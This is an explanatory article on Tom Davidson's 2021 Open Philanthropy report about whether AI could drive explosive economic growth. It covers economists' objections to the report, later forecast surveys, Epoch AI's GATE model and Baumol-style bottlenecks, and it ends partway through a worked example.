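# Economists' objections to Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on AI and explosive growth

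## The report and the economists who reviewed it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what an economy produces. The usual measure for the world is gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced in a year. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Part of that growth comes from a rising population and part from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. The rest is frontier growth, the growth of income per person in the technologically leading countries, which has stayed near 2% a year since the late nineteenth century.

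In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a long study of whether artificial intelligence could break this pattern. Davidson used "explosive growth" to mean GWP growing by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles about every 2.6 years. In a shorter companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he illustrated this pace with historical examples. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into their factories and homes; with growth ten times as fast, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk. At that faster rate, it would have taken four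 years to get from there to some 3.5 billion smartphone users.

Open Philanthropy funds work on the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to know how soon such AI might arrive. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted an estimate of about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100 for "transformative" AI, which she defined as AI that drives GWP growth of roughly 20–30% a year. Those are high odds for an extraordinary claim, so Davidson checked whether economics gave strong enough reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100 to reject them. He found none, and concluded that explosive growth this century was "plausible but far from certain", with a probability of at least 10%. This conclusion is modest enough that a critic who gives explosive growth a one-in-eight chance still agrees with it.

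### Three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously

Davidson's most ambitious argument starts with economic growth ten thousand years ago. Estimates of gross world product that far back are rough, but they put its doubling time at around 3,000 years. Growth has since been super-exponential over the long run, meaning that the yearly growth rate has itself risen. Some growth economists explain this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. They think growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because families in rich countries had begun to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI systems able to do people's work would make up for the slower population growth, and growth would accelerate again.

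Another argument for the same conclusion relies on the models that economists built to describe growth since 1900, rather than on ancient history. It changes one assumption in those models, that machines need people to work them. Davidson used laptops as an example. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion, the next billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be left to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means equipment, buildings and other durable things that help to produce output. If firms could also build an AI system that does with a laptop whatever a person could do, there would be no shortage of users, and laptops and AI systems together could go on adding to output for much longer. Davidson found that the standard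 models often produce explosive growth under that assumption.

The remaining argument is an appeal to ignorance. Growth has changed pace before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth is a short part of the record. Growth seems to have risen between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, slowed for about a thousand years, then climbed far above its old peak. Anyone who had assumed the slowdown was permanent would have been wrong. This argument is hard to refute, but it is only a reason not to put the probability of explosive growth at zero, and doesn't help a forecaster choose between 2% and 50%.

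Davidson specified that the AI would need to replace human workers in most jobs, including frontier science, starting new businesses, and running and upgrading factories. A chatbot that makes office workers somewhat faster falls well short of this. For modelling, he used a simplified case he called "AI robots", in which each robot replaces one human worker, in production or in research, and does the work more cheaply.

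### The loop between ideas and people

The argument from long-run history depends on distinguishing accumulable inputs, which increase when output increases, from other inputs. Machines are the clearest example, since a richer economy uses part of its output to build more of them. When food was scarce, people were accumulable too, because a bigger harvest allowed the population to grow. Technology was also accumulable, though indirectly, because more output meant more people and therefore more inventors.

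Davidson's companion post gives a stylised example in which every hundred new ideas (a better way of farming, a custom that keeps people healthier) allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with its first hundred. The doubled population has more people to think of ideas, so it finds the next hundred in 1,000 years, and the hundred after that takes 300. Population grows faster and faster, and GWP grows with it.

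The acceleration comes from increasing returns, which means that doubling the inputs more than doubles output. Davidson took the explanation from the economist Paul Romer, who stressed in 1990 that ideas are non-rival. Every factory can use the same solar panel design at once, whereas a machine or a worker can serve only one factory at a time. Doubling the world's factories and workers would double output without any new ideas. Doubling the level of technology as well would make each factory produce more, so output would more than double.

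Increasing returns make growth accelerate when people reinvest a fixed share of output. If doubling all the accumulable inputs multiplies output by 2.3, people add 2.3 times as much each year to a stock that is only twice as large, so the growth rate rises by about 15%. The next doubling of inputs then comes sooner and raises the rate again. The growth rate would stay the same if output only doubled, and would fall by a quarter if output rose by half.

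In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft, Anton Korinek wrote that growth depends on the returns to the factors an economy can accumulate. With decreasing returns, growth dies out unless something outside the model sustains it. With constant returns it is exponential, and with increasing returns it is super-exponential. The draft had focused on whether labour in particular was growing. Korinek suggested asking instead which factors matter for production, which of them people can accumulate, and what combined returns those have. Davidson liked the framing and rewrote the report around it.

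On this theory, extra output led to extra people until around 1880, when the loop broke. People in the richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition, so new ideas made people richer without leading them to have more children. Machines and technology went on reinforcing each other, but with realistic diminishing returns to research, this effect was too weak to keep growth accelerating. Population continued to rise for other reasons, the number of researchers rose with it, and frontier growth settled at a steady 2%.

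Davidson had reached this view while testing a model by his colleague David Roodman, who had fitted an accelerating curve to 12,000 years of GWP. Davidson pointed out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that steady growth since 1880 is compatible with an accelerating loop, because the same models produce both, depending on whether more output brings more people.

Growth levelled off soon after the loop broke, as the theory requires, which supports it. But this is one turning point, and economists designed several of these models already knowing the long-run pattern, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Davidson warned against trusting the models too far. He also reported that most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution that raised the growth rate once. For independent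 support, he cited the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. The regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. This fits a loop in which people produce ideas, but five regions make a small sample, and Eurasia, for one, may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

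AI would restore the loop by allowing greater wealth to produce more thinkers once again. Better ideas would lead to better chips, more efficient software and more wealth to spend on computers. More AI systems could then run, and they would produce more ideas. The speculative step is replacing people with AI systems. If some part of discovering or applying ideas still needs people, the number of people will keep limiting the whole process, much as it does now.

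### The research equation

Growth economists write the production of ideas as a short equation:

new ideas = δ × A^φ × L^λ

The left-hand side is the amount by which technology improves in a year. The symbols on the right mean the following.

- A is the existing stock of ideas, or the level of technology.
- L is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
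- φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Above zero, old ideas help people find new ones. Below zero, earlier researchers have already taken the easy finds.
- λ (lambda) measures what additional researchers contribute. At 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so each further 1% of progress takes more research effort than the last, and a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. To keep the growth rate constant, the number of researchers has to keep rising. If it rises at a rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λ × n ÷ (1 − φ). For example, if λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology settles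 into growing by 2% a year.

Models of this type are called semi-endogenous, and their best-known advocate is Charles (Chad) Jones, a different economist from the reviewer Ben Jones. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that these models, or similar ones, explain the steady growth of the modern era. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a good deal this century, and if growth in the number of researchers slows with it, income growth in these models slows too. Davidson therefore treated stagnation as a serious possibility alongside explosive growth. The same equation can produce either, depending largely on what happens to L.

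The special case φ = 1 shows why steady growth is hard to explain in any other way. A then drops out of the denominator, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. But φ has to equal 1 exactly. If it is slightly lower, growth fades towards zero, and if it is slightly higher, growth rises towards infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Jakub Growiec argued in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (2010) that every model of exponential growth needs one. Davidson relied on an earlier proof by Growiec, from 2007, to make the same point, and Growiec later became one of his reviewers. Davidson took the result as a reason to suspect that the last 150 years of steady growth were a temporary phase.

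The equation can also be used to compare the eras. Suppose, for simplicity, that in the centuries before 1880 every doubling of technology allowed the population to double, and with it the number of people having ideas. L then rises in step with A. With λ still at 1 and φ at 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A, so it doubles each time technology improves fourfold. If φ is −1 instead, the growth rate in this simple version halves each time technology doubles. Davidson likewise said that the long-run models give accelerating growth unless diminishing returns to research are very steep.

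The loop is stronger in the AI robot case because L now counts AI systems, which people or other machines build out of output. If machines also do all the work of production, output is proportional to the number of machines multiplied by the level of technology, and the stock of machines grows at a rate equal to the share of output reinvested times the output per machine. For example, if each machine produces a quarter of its own value every year and its owners reinvest a fifth of that, the stock grows by 5% a year, ignoring wear and tear. The growth rate rises to 10% when the level of technology doubles, and to 30% when it reaches six times its original level. A low φ slows this rise in the growth rate but does not stop it, because the growing number of machines keeps the research going.

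This very simple model leaves out land, energy, government, jobs that machines cannot do, and customers who already have as much as they want. Most of the reviewers' objections start from one of these omissions.

### Who the reviewers were

Before the reviews, the best evidence on what economists thought came from a survey about growth up to 2100. Every expert in it was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson acknowledged that this clashed with the possibility he was defending, but he saw reasons to discount it. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century only, and had not mentioned advanced AI or any other mechanism that might speed up growth. It also had not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.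 Reviewers of Davidson's report, by contrast, had his full argument and could say where they thought it failed.

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews and published those whose writers gave permission. An appendix to the report links to eight. According to Davidson, Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version. Korinek, Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel commented on drafts, and Davidson cautioned that he had changed the report significantly after some of the reviews were written. Chad Jones, Roodman and the researcher Carl Shulman were among others who helped but have no review on the list. The published reviews are therefore a selection that depends partly on Open Philanthropy's choices and partly on which reviewers agreed to publication.

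Five of the eight were academic economists in 2021: Jones at Northwestern University, Vollrath at the University of Houston, Gaggl at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Korinek at the University of Virginia, and Growiec at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. Trammell, who was earlier in his academic career, was an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Garfinkel worked at Oxford on the governance of AI and came to the study of growth from outside economics. His essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* grew out of what he called a "hobby project". Aschenbrenner never took up an academic career in economics. In a podcast excerpt reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024), he recalled that the economist Tyler Cowen had ranked him among the best young economists Cowen had met, then advised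 him against graduate school.

Several of these people had helped write the literature Davidson used. Jones co-wrote "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, and Davidson discusses that paper's arguments against runaway growth at length. Korinek and Trammell had surveyed economists' models of growth under advanced AI in 2020. Vollrath had just published a book, *Fully Grown*, on why growth in rich countries had slowed. These specialists knew the models well and already thought the question was worth asking.

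Korinek and Vollrath answered questions from Davidson about the framing of the report, the knife-edge problem and anything he had missed. Gaggl, who spent about seven hours on the material, sent a letter, and Jones wrote a short essay. Davidson replied to Jones, Vollrath and Gaggl, and the published documents include the exchanges. In Korinek's review, he inserted notes to mark where he had since changed the report, because the published version no longer contains some of what Korinek criticised. Besides the new framing around accumulable inputs, Davidson clarified the distinction between growth that a model explains and growth that it takes as given, and he added a warning that all existing growth models might omit something important.

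### What they concluded

The reviewers did not all answer the same question, so their verdicts are easy to misread. The table lists each verdict and the condition it depends on.

| Reviewer | Version read | What the verdict assumes | Verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Final | Nothing specific about AI | Growth of 30% a year is "very unlikely" | Declined to give one |
| Vollrath | Final | AI that can replace humans in all tasks | Explosive growth of productivity is possible; explosive growth of GWP is not to be expected | About 20% for productivity; near 0% for GWP |
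| Gaggl | Final | AI takes over the production of ideas, or all production, while humans stay in charge | A few decades of explosive growth are conceivable; whether it could last is doubtful | None |
| Korinek | Draft | Nothing specific about AI; he was weighing ways to extrapolate the past | Some weight on exponential growth, some on super-exponential growth, and significant weight on neither pattern holding | None |

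Davidson's estimate involves two steps. AI able to do human work has to arrive in time, and explosive growth then has to follow from it. Doubt about either step can make the overall probability low. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Ben Jones considered the two steps together and judged 30% growth to be substantially less likely than the report implied. He declined to give a number, so the size of his disagreement with Davidson is unknown. "Very unlikely" might mean 5%, which is not far from Davidson's lower bound of 10%, or one in a thousand.

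Vollrath's verdict is harsher than Jones's, though their wording sounds similar. He was asked to suppose that the AI already existed and could replace people in every task, so his near-zero figure applies only to the second step. The figure depends on distinguishing output from productivity, which is the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital. Vollrath thought there was about a one in five chance that productivity would explode but GWP would not, because people might use the gains to work less and to buy things that improve slowly. In the emails that followed, he conceded that productivity might rise a hundredfold or even a thousandfold before the drag he had in mind halted it, and that this might take decades or centuries. He did not revise the near-zero figure, and it is unclear how firmly he still held it.

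Gaggl is closer to a supporter. He called Davidson's overall assessment quite reasonable, but had doubts about how long such growth could last once everyone was extremely rich. Davidson's definition does not require growth to continue beyond that point. If GWP grew by more than 30% a year for twenty years and then levelled off, that would count as explosive growth and would leave the world economy about 190 times larger.

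Korinek's answer weakens the case for both explosive growth and another century of 2% growth, because anyone who sees a significant chance that no past pattern will continue has less reason to extrapolate from the long historical curve or to expect 2% growth to persist. He thought super-exponential growth was worth taking seriously over timescales that matter to humans, though not forever. He also suspected that several unrelated processes had happened to produce the growth rates in the historical record, and Davidson agreed.

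## Whether growth models fitted to the past can be projected forward

A forecast for 2100 starts from a default, the path a forecaster expects without a special reason to depart from it. One default is that world growth stays at 3% a year, which would make the world economy about ten times larger in 2100 than it was in 2021. Another is that growth keeps accelerating, as it has over the longer record. Davidson described growth as taking thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then a few hundred years to reach 3%. Continuing that sequence gives 30% a year within a few decades. The reviewers disagreed about which default to use, and Korinek doubted that either was safe.

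### Where the burden of proof lies

Vollrath had the impression that the report took explosive growth as its default and then weighed reasons to abandon it. He would have started from growth of 1–4% a year, the range since about 1850, and looked for reasons to depart from that. He wrote that economists' models of modern growth rest on plausible mechanisms, and that it is very hard to make those models produce explosive growth. He saw no theory behind the extrapolation from ancient history.

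He illustrated this with his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year, a growth rate of 200%. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds by the age of 18, but she actually weighed a little over 100 pounds. Biologists' explanation of why children stop growing depends on hormone levels crossing certain thresholds, but it is still a far better guide to adult weight than the trend of the first year.

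The example counts against projecting any growth rate without a theory, including 2%. Vollrath accepted this, noting that someone in 1750 who looked at all the available evidence would have forecast no growth. He did not think he was entitled to project 1–4% without justification either. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that economists have only one world economy to study, whereas doctors know when children stop growing because they have watched many of them grow up.

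Davidson replied that he had never meant explosive growth to be the default. He had wanted to contrast two trends, the steady growth of the last 150 years and the accelerating growth of the last 10,000. He edited the abstract, which he thought might have caused the confusion. The published report puts more weight on the recent trend for the near future, because the data for that trend are newer and better, and increasing weight on the long trend for more distant dates.

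Vollrath and Davidson disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Vollrath wanted the report to set out the conditions under which explosive growth could occur, and Davidson's main claim is already conditional, since it applies only if AI can replace workers. Vollrath also thought that using AI in research was the best argument for explosive growth. The choice of default matters most to a forecaster who knows nothing about AI and must rely only on the two curves.

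### One curve, several causes

Korinek objected to relying on either curve. He wrote that growth models are very general descriptions of emergent phenomena, patterns that arise from many separate actions without anyone planning them. Economists do not fully understand these patterns, so they cannot tell how long a given description will hold. He thought even the roughly exponential growth of the past two centuries might be a coincidence.

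He compared economic growth to growth in the size of living things. For billions of years every organism was a single cell, and the maximum size hardly increased. Multicellular life then brought a sudden increase, and by the time of the dinosaurs the trend would have looked super-exponential. Anyone who projected it forward would expect today's largest animals to be infinitely big, or at least tall enough to reach the moon. The sizes up to that point showed no sign of a limit, and an observer would have needed to know something about bones, food and body heat to predict one.

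Korinek suspected that several unrelated processes could produce one smooth curve. For example, if electricity raised incomes by 2% a year for fifty years, the spread of schooling did the same for the next fifty, and computers did so for fifty more, a chart would show 150 years of steady growth. An economist could fit one equation to it, but the equation would not show that growth in the following year depended on finding a fourth source.

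He attributed the change in growth at the start of the Industrial Revolution to a structural break, a change in the underlying relationships between inputs and output. After such a break, older data are a poor guide to future growth. This makes the long curve less useful for forecasting, but does not make explosive growth impossible. Davidson pointed out that anyone who attributes past accelerations to sudden steps still has to explain why there will be no more of them. AI that replaced labour would itself be a structural break, and Korinek gave it as an example.

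These comments led Davidson to add his warning about what growth models might omit. He conceded less about his conclusion, which never depended on the long curve alone. His argument from ignorance is that even a forecaster who rejects both curves has no strong reason to rule out a change in the pace of growth. Korinek's objections support that argument more than they weaken it.

### The knife-edge dispute

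Another reason Davidson doubted that 2% growth would last was that economists have tried for decades to build models in which steady exponential growth arises without special assumptions, and have found it very difficult. One such assumption, known as a knife-edge condition, is that φ equals exactly 1 in the research equation. Growiec's 2007 proof, which extended a 2004 proof by Christiaans, showed that a wide class of models needs a similar condition. As Davidson acknowledged, the proof does not show that such conditions are implausible, since some economic mechanism might hold a parameter at the required value.

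The condition is less strict over a century than over an unlimited future. If technology starts out growing at a rate g and the number of researchers stays fixed, the research equation gives its growth rate t years later as

g ÷ (1 + (1 − φ) × g × t).

Starting from 2%, the growth rate after 80 years depends on φ as follows.

| φ | Growth rate after 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.85% |
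| 1 | 2% |
| 1.05 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 10%, heading for infinity 20 years later |

A φ slightly above or below 1 would make almost no visible difference by 2100, so the argument is persuasive only if φ is far from 1. There is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, which implies a φ well below 1. In a model with a fixed number of researchers, growth then slows.

Vollrath objected that Davidson was criticising models economists had already abandoned. He agreed that Romer's original model had a knife edge and made predictions that turned out to be wrong. Semi-endogenous models, in which steady growth needs a growing number of researchers, avoid the problem because they work for a range of values of φ. Davidson had argued in the report that these models have their own knife edge, since they give steady growth only if the population grows at a constant exponential rate. Vollrath considered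 this a different kind of condition, because people can observe population growth, unlike φ, and because the models describe how research affects productivity whether or not the population grows exponentially.

The two men disagreed largely about what to call the condition. Both expected productivity growth to slow if population growth slows and nothing replaces the missing researchers. In the earlier example, technology grew by 2% a year when the number of researchers grew by 1% a year. If the number of researchers grew by only 0.5% a year, technology growth would eventually settle at 1%.

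Korinek thought the whole line of argument proved less than it seemed to. He wrote that any theory that makes predictions has to restrict what can happen, and that Newtonian physics does so very strictly. It requires the force of gravity to weaken with exactly the square of the distance, and physicists do not treat this precision as a reason to doubt the theory. He thought a restriction should be judged by whether it is plausible and fits the evidence. He found the report reasonably balanced on that point, though he wanted a stronger warning that the underlying relationships might change.

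Davidson also discussed a possible counterexample, a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto. In this model, increasing returns to research would normally accelerate growth, but growth also attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Market incentives bring in just enough firms to keep growth steady. Davidson doubted the details because the model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated. It also implies that output would become infinite in a finite time if a government banned new firms. Even so, he thought the model suggested that markets might contain some balancing force, and he came to see steady growth as slightly more likely.

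The knife-edge argument supports only the limited claim that growth theory gives no good reason to expect another century of growth at exactly 2%. The models that Davidson and Vollrath both preferred imply slower growth unless something like AI adds to the number of researchers. A forecaster who rejects steady growth because of the knife-edge argument should therefore first consider stagnation.

### Why growth data cannot date the arrival of AI

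The models that fit the long-run history of growth depend on a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who then produce more output. That loop stopped operating around 1880. Davidson concluded that nobody should trust the models' forecasts of explosive growth unless AI can replace human workers.

It would therefore be circular to use Roodman's fitted curve, for example, to forecast when AI will replace workers. The curve gives 2043 as its median date for the first year of explosive growth, but that date depends on the assumption that the old loop between output and labour has been running all along. The assumption would be justified only if the AI had already been built.

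Davidson asked Korinek whether this meant that forecasters should not use the models to predict when transformative AI will arrive, even as one method among several. Korinek agreed that it did. If acceleration requires a structural break, data from before the break cannot show when it will happen. Forecasting from growth data would require evidence of some slow background process, such as technology becoming steadily better at substituting for labour over the past two centuries, and Korinek saw no clear sign of one.

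Dates therefore have to come from outside growth economics. Davidson cited three estimates of the chance that AI able to do all human work will exist by 2080. A survey of AI practitioners gave about 30% or 60%, depending on the wording of the question. Cotra's estimate, which starts from the computing power needed to match a human brain, was about 70%. An earlier study of his own, which used historical analogies, gave about 15%. He separately put the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying one third by the lowest and highest estimates gives 5% and 23%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about when such AI will arrive, which growth models can't reduce.

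Korinek suggested a different use for growth models. In his account, growth accelerates when there are increasing returns to all the accumulable inputs together, and he proposed watching whether the economy is moving closer to that condition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, wrote the condition in a form that makes this easier. They considered an economy that can use its output to buy both machines and research. In the notation of the research equation, returns are increasing when

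λ ÷ (1 − φ) + β > 1.

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1%. The other term is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Using an estimate of 0.32 for this second term in the United States, they found that β has to exceed 0.68. If machines could do all the work, doubling their number would roughly double output, so β would be close to 1 and the economy would easily pass the test. While machines still need people to run them, β is much lower. Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that growth could be explosive without passing this test. With only constant returns, output could grow by more than 30% a year if AI workers were cheap enough and people saved enough of their income to build them quickly.

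### What economists now forecast

Experts surveyed in 2018 forecast, on average, that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Bell curves fitted to their answers put the chance of explosive growth far below 1%. Davidson discounted the survey because of the respondents' limited expertise, the information they had seen and the lack of a question about unlikely outcomes.

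Asking about average growth also hides short bursts. An economy that grew by 2% a year for seventy years and then by 30% a year for ten would average about 5% a year. Every respondent was at least 90% confident that the average would be below 5%, so their answers imply that such a decade is unlikely, but less strongly than the comparison between 2% and 30% suggests.

A newer survey deals with most of Davidson's reservations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), about growth in the United States (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Nearly all the economists worked on AI or on growth and technology, and respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute ran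 the project and Open Philanthropy paid for it. Trammell, one of Davidson's reviewers, co-wrote the paper.

Respondents gave one overall forecast, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, do years of research in months or days, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. The scenarios described what AI would be able to do, and respondents could assume that businesses would be slow to adopt it.

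The table shows the median forecasts for yearly growth in 2045–49. The range runs from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

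The economists' main forecast is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are around 2% for the next few years, but almost the same as actual growth in 2021–25. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and even under that scenario no group's forecast was close to 30%. In a separate 2025 poll of leading American economists, which Karger and colleagues also describe, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

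This disagreement with Davidson is about how AI would affect growth. Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in the economists' long-run forecasts came from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how fast AI would improve. Many economists pointed to past technologies such as electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the results, reports that some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

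The last of these reasons is open to Vollrath's objection to his own view, that no economy had sustained 2% growth in 1750 either. When economists base their forecasts on past growth rates, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those rates. The argument from slow adoption is stronger because it rests on a mechanism, but a delay of several decades after 2030 would still leave time for explosive growth before 2100.

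The survey also doesn't fully resolve Davidson's reservation about unlikely outcomes. Its pooled distributions cut off growth forecasts at 10% a year to keep extreme answers from dominating, although some experts forecast much higher growth. In these distributions, the economists collectively put a 10% chance on growth above about 8.4% by mid-century in the rapid scenario. How much of that 10% chance applies to growth above 30% is unknown.

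Other answers in the survey allow a rough check on Korinek's condition. In a competitive economy, β is close to the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. American workers received about 55.5% of output in 2025, which leaves 44.5% for everything else. Adding 0.32 for research gives 0.77, below the threshold of 1. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected workers' share to fall to 45% by 2050, which raises the total to 0.87. The AI experts expected 40%, which raises it to 0.92.

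By this test, neither group expects the economy to reach increasing returns by 2050, which is consistent with their modest growth forecasts. The calculation probably overstates how close the economy is to increasing returns, because income that does not go to workers includes land rent and monopoly profits, and because research today depends on skilled people, whose numbers money cannot quickly increase. Korinek's test could also give little warning, because income shares would change only once firms were using the new AI.

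### A model driven by computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tried to supply the background process that Korinek could not find in the growth data. Its model, which it described in *GATE* (2025), links economic growth to the amount of computing power available for AI. The model works as a loop:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips, data centres, and research into better hardware and software.
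2. This spending increases "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.
3. Larger training runs allow AI to do a larger share of the tasks that people do now. More computing power for running the finished systems adds the equivalent of more workers on each of those tasks.
4. Output rises, and some of the increase goes back into AI.

To solve the model, Epoch assumed that a single benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximise people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much computing power automating each share of the work will take. In the model, automation brings smaller gains when tasks depend heavily on one another, and building up machines or computing power quickly costs extra. Epoch based the default settings partly on published estimates, and users can change them.

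With those defaults, the model gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI itself called far too aggressive to be plausible. To moderate the results, it added three features that are off by default. The first reduces AI companies' investment, because they cannot capture all the benefits of their research. The second makes investors unsure how much work AI can automate, and the third limits how easily displaced workers move to other tasks. According to Epoch AI's report on its work in 2025, the model can produce explosive growth even when automation is uncertain, with more than a fifth of each year's output going back into AI.

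Actual investment has been far smaller. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, not all of it for AI. That is about 1.5% of American output and a smaller share of the world's. Part of the gap arises because the imaginary planner can foresee the returns to automation and direct the whole economy's savings towards it. Real companies have to persuade investors who may doubt those returns, and they compete with one another for customers and chips.

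The model's omissions could bias its results in different directions. It leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its estimates of the speed of automation too high. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, including any help AI gives to researchers in other fields, and Epoch thought this might make its growth estimates too low. Including AI's effect on that research would often have made output accelerate without limit, which would have been hard to handle in a model where the planner weighs all future consumption.

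*GATE* avoids Korinek's problem with dating AI's arrival because it does not need to infer the date from past growth. In the model, computing power increases each year and drives automation. But the amount of computing power needed to automate a given share of human work is an assumption, which Epoch lists among the model's highly uncertain inputs. If the true requirement is higher than the default setting, automation will come later than the model projects, and growth data from before then cannot be used to correct the error.

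## How a few slow-improving tasks can hold back the whole economy

Even if AI took over most human work, the pace of growth could still depend on the work that remains. This was Ben Jones's main technological objection in his review. He called the slow-improving parts of an economy "bottlenecks", because they limit total output when nothing else can replace them. The argument builds on the work of the economist William Baumol, who described in 1967 how spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, a shift known as the Baumol effect.

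### Farming and computing

Jones illustrated the effect with a record from 2018, when a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu, 2022) gives a higher figure for a 12-hour harvest that year, 2.6 million kilograms (about 5.7 million pounds), but the argument does not depend on the difference.

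A machine like this lets a farmer produce far more corn, and competition between farmers brings the price down. People buy somewhat more corn when it is cheap, but corn can't replace a haircut or a hospital visit, so they spend much of what they save on other things. Corn's share of total spending falls. Growth in the whole economy is an average of growth in each product, weighted by how much people spend on it, so the next improvement in corn farming adds less to overall growth than the last one. Agriculture once made up about half of American GDP and now makes up about 2%, so even doubling farm productivity would raise total output by less than 2%.

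Mechanised farming still raised incomes, because once a few farmers could feed everybody, most farm workers could move to factories, schools and hospitals, and the economy gained whatever they produced there. But that gain comes only once, because when hardly any workers remain on farms, better harvesters can free few more.

Computing is a closer parallel to AI, because nearly every industry uses computers. According to Jones, the number of calculations that a given amount of money buys has risen by more than 30% a year, the rate at which the whole economy would have to grow to meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth. American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed over the same period. Calculations became extremely cheap, but generating electricity, traveling across town, repairing windows, and treating broken limbs remained expensive.

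In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University measured the share of American private business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An input with a 3% share that improves by 30% a year adds only about 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth. Jones and Liu point out that investment in computing equipment, unlike farming, has held up as a share of GDP, and they suggest that computers kept taking over new tasks as they became cheaper. The two findings are compatible because investment is what firms spend on new equipment, while the income share is based on what all their equipment earns. Both findings use data from before most of the spending on AI data centres, so the income share may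 have risen again.

### The buyer's side

Vollrath reached the same conclusion by starting from what people want to buy. Americans have become very good at making refrigerators, but they still buy just one and spend the savings on a holiday, an operation or a class. Shoes and live concerts are complements, meaning people want some of each, whereas different brands of shoes are close substitutes.

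Whether a product's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one product replaces another. If the elasticity between two products is 0.5 and the price of one halves relative to the other, buyers increase their relative purchases of the product whose price fell by about 41%. That doesn't make up for the lower price, so relative spending on it falls by about 29%. At an elasticity of 1, relative spending would stay the same, and above 1 it would rise.

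In Vollrath's example, productivity rises by 50% a year for product A and by 10% a year for product B. The table shows what happens if people start by spending equal amounts on each and the elasticity is 0.5. Each year, the price of B then rises by about 36% relative to the price of A, and spending on B rises by about 17% relative to spending on A.

| Years from the start | Share of spending on A | Growth of the whole economy |
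|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% |

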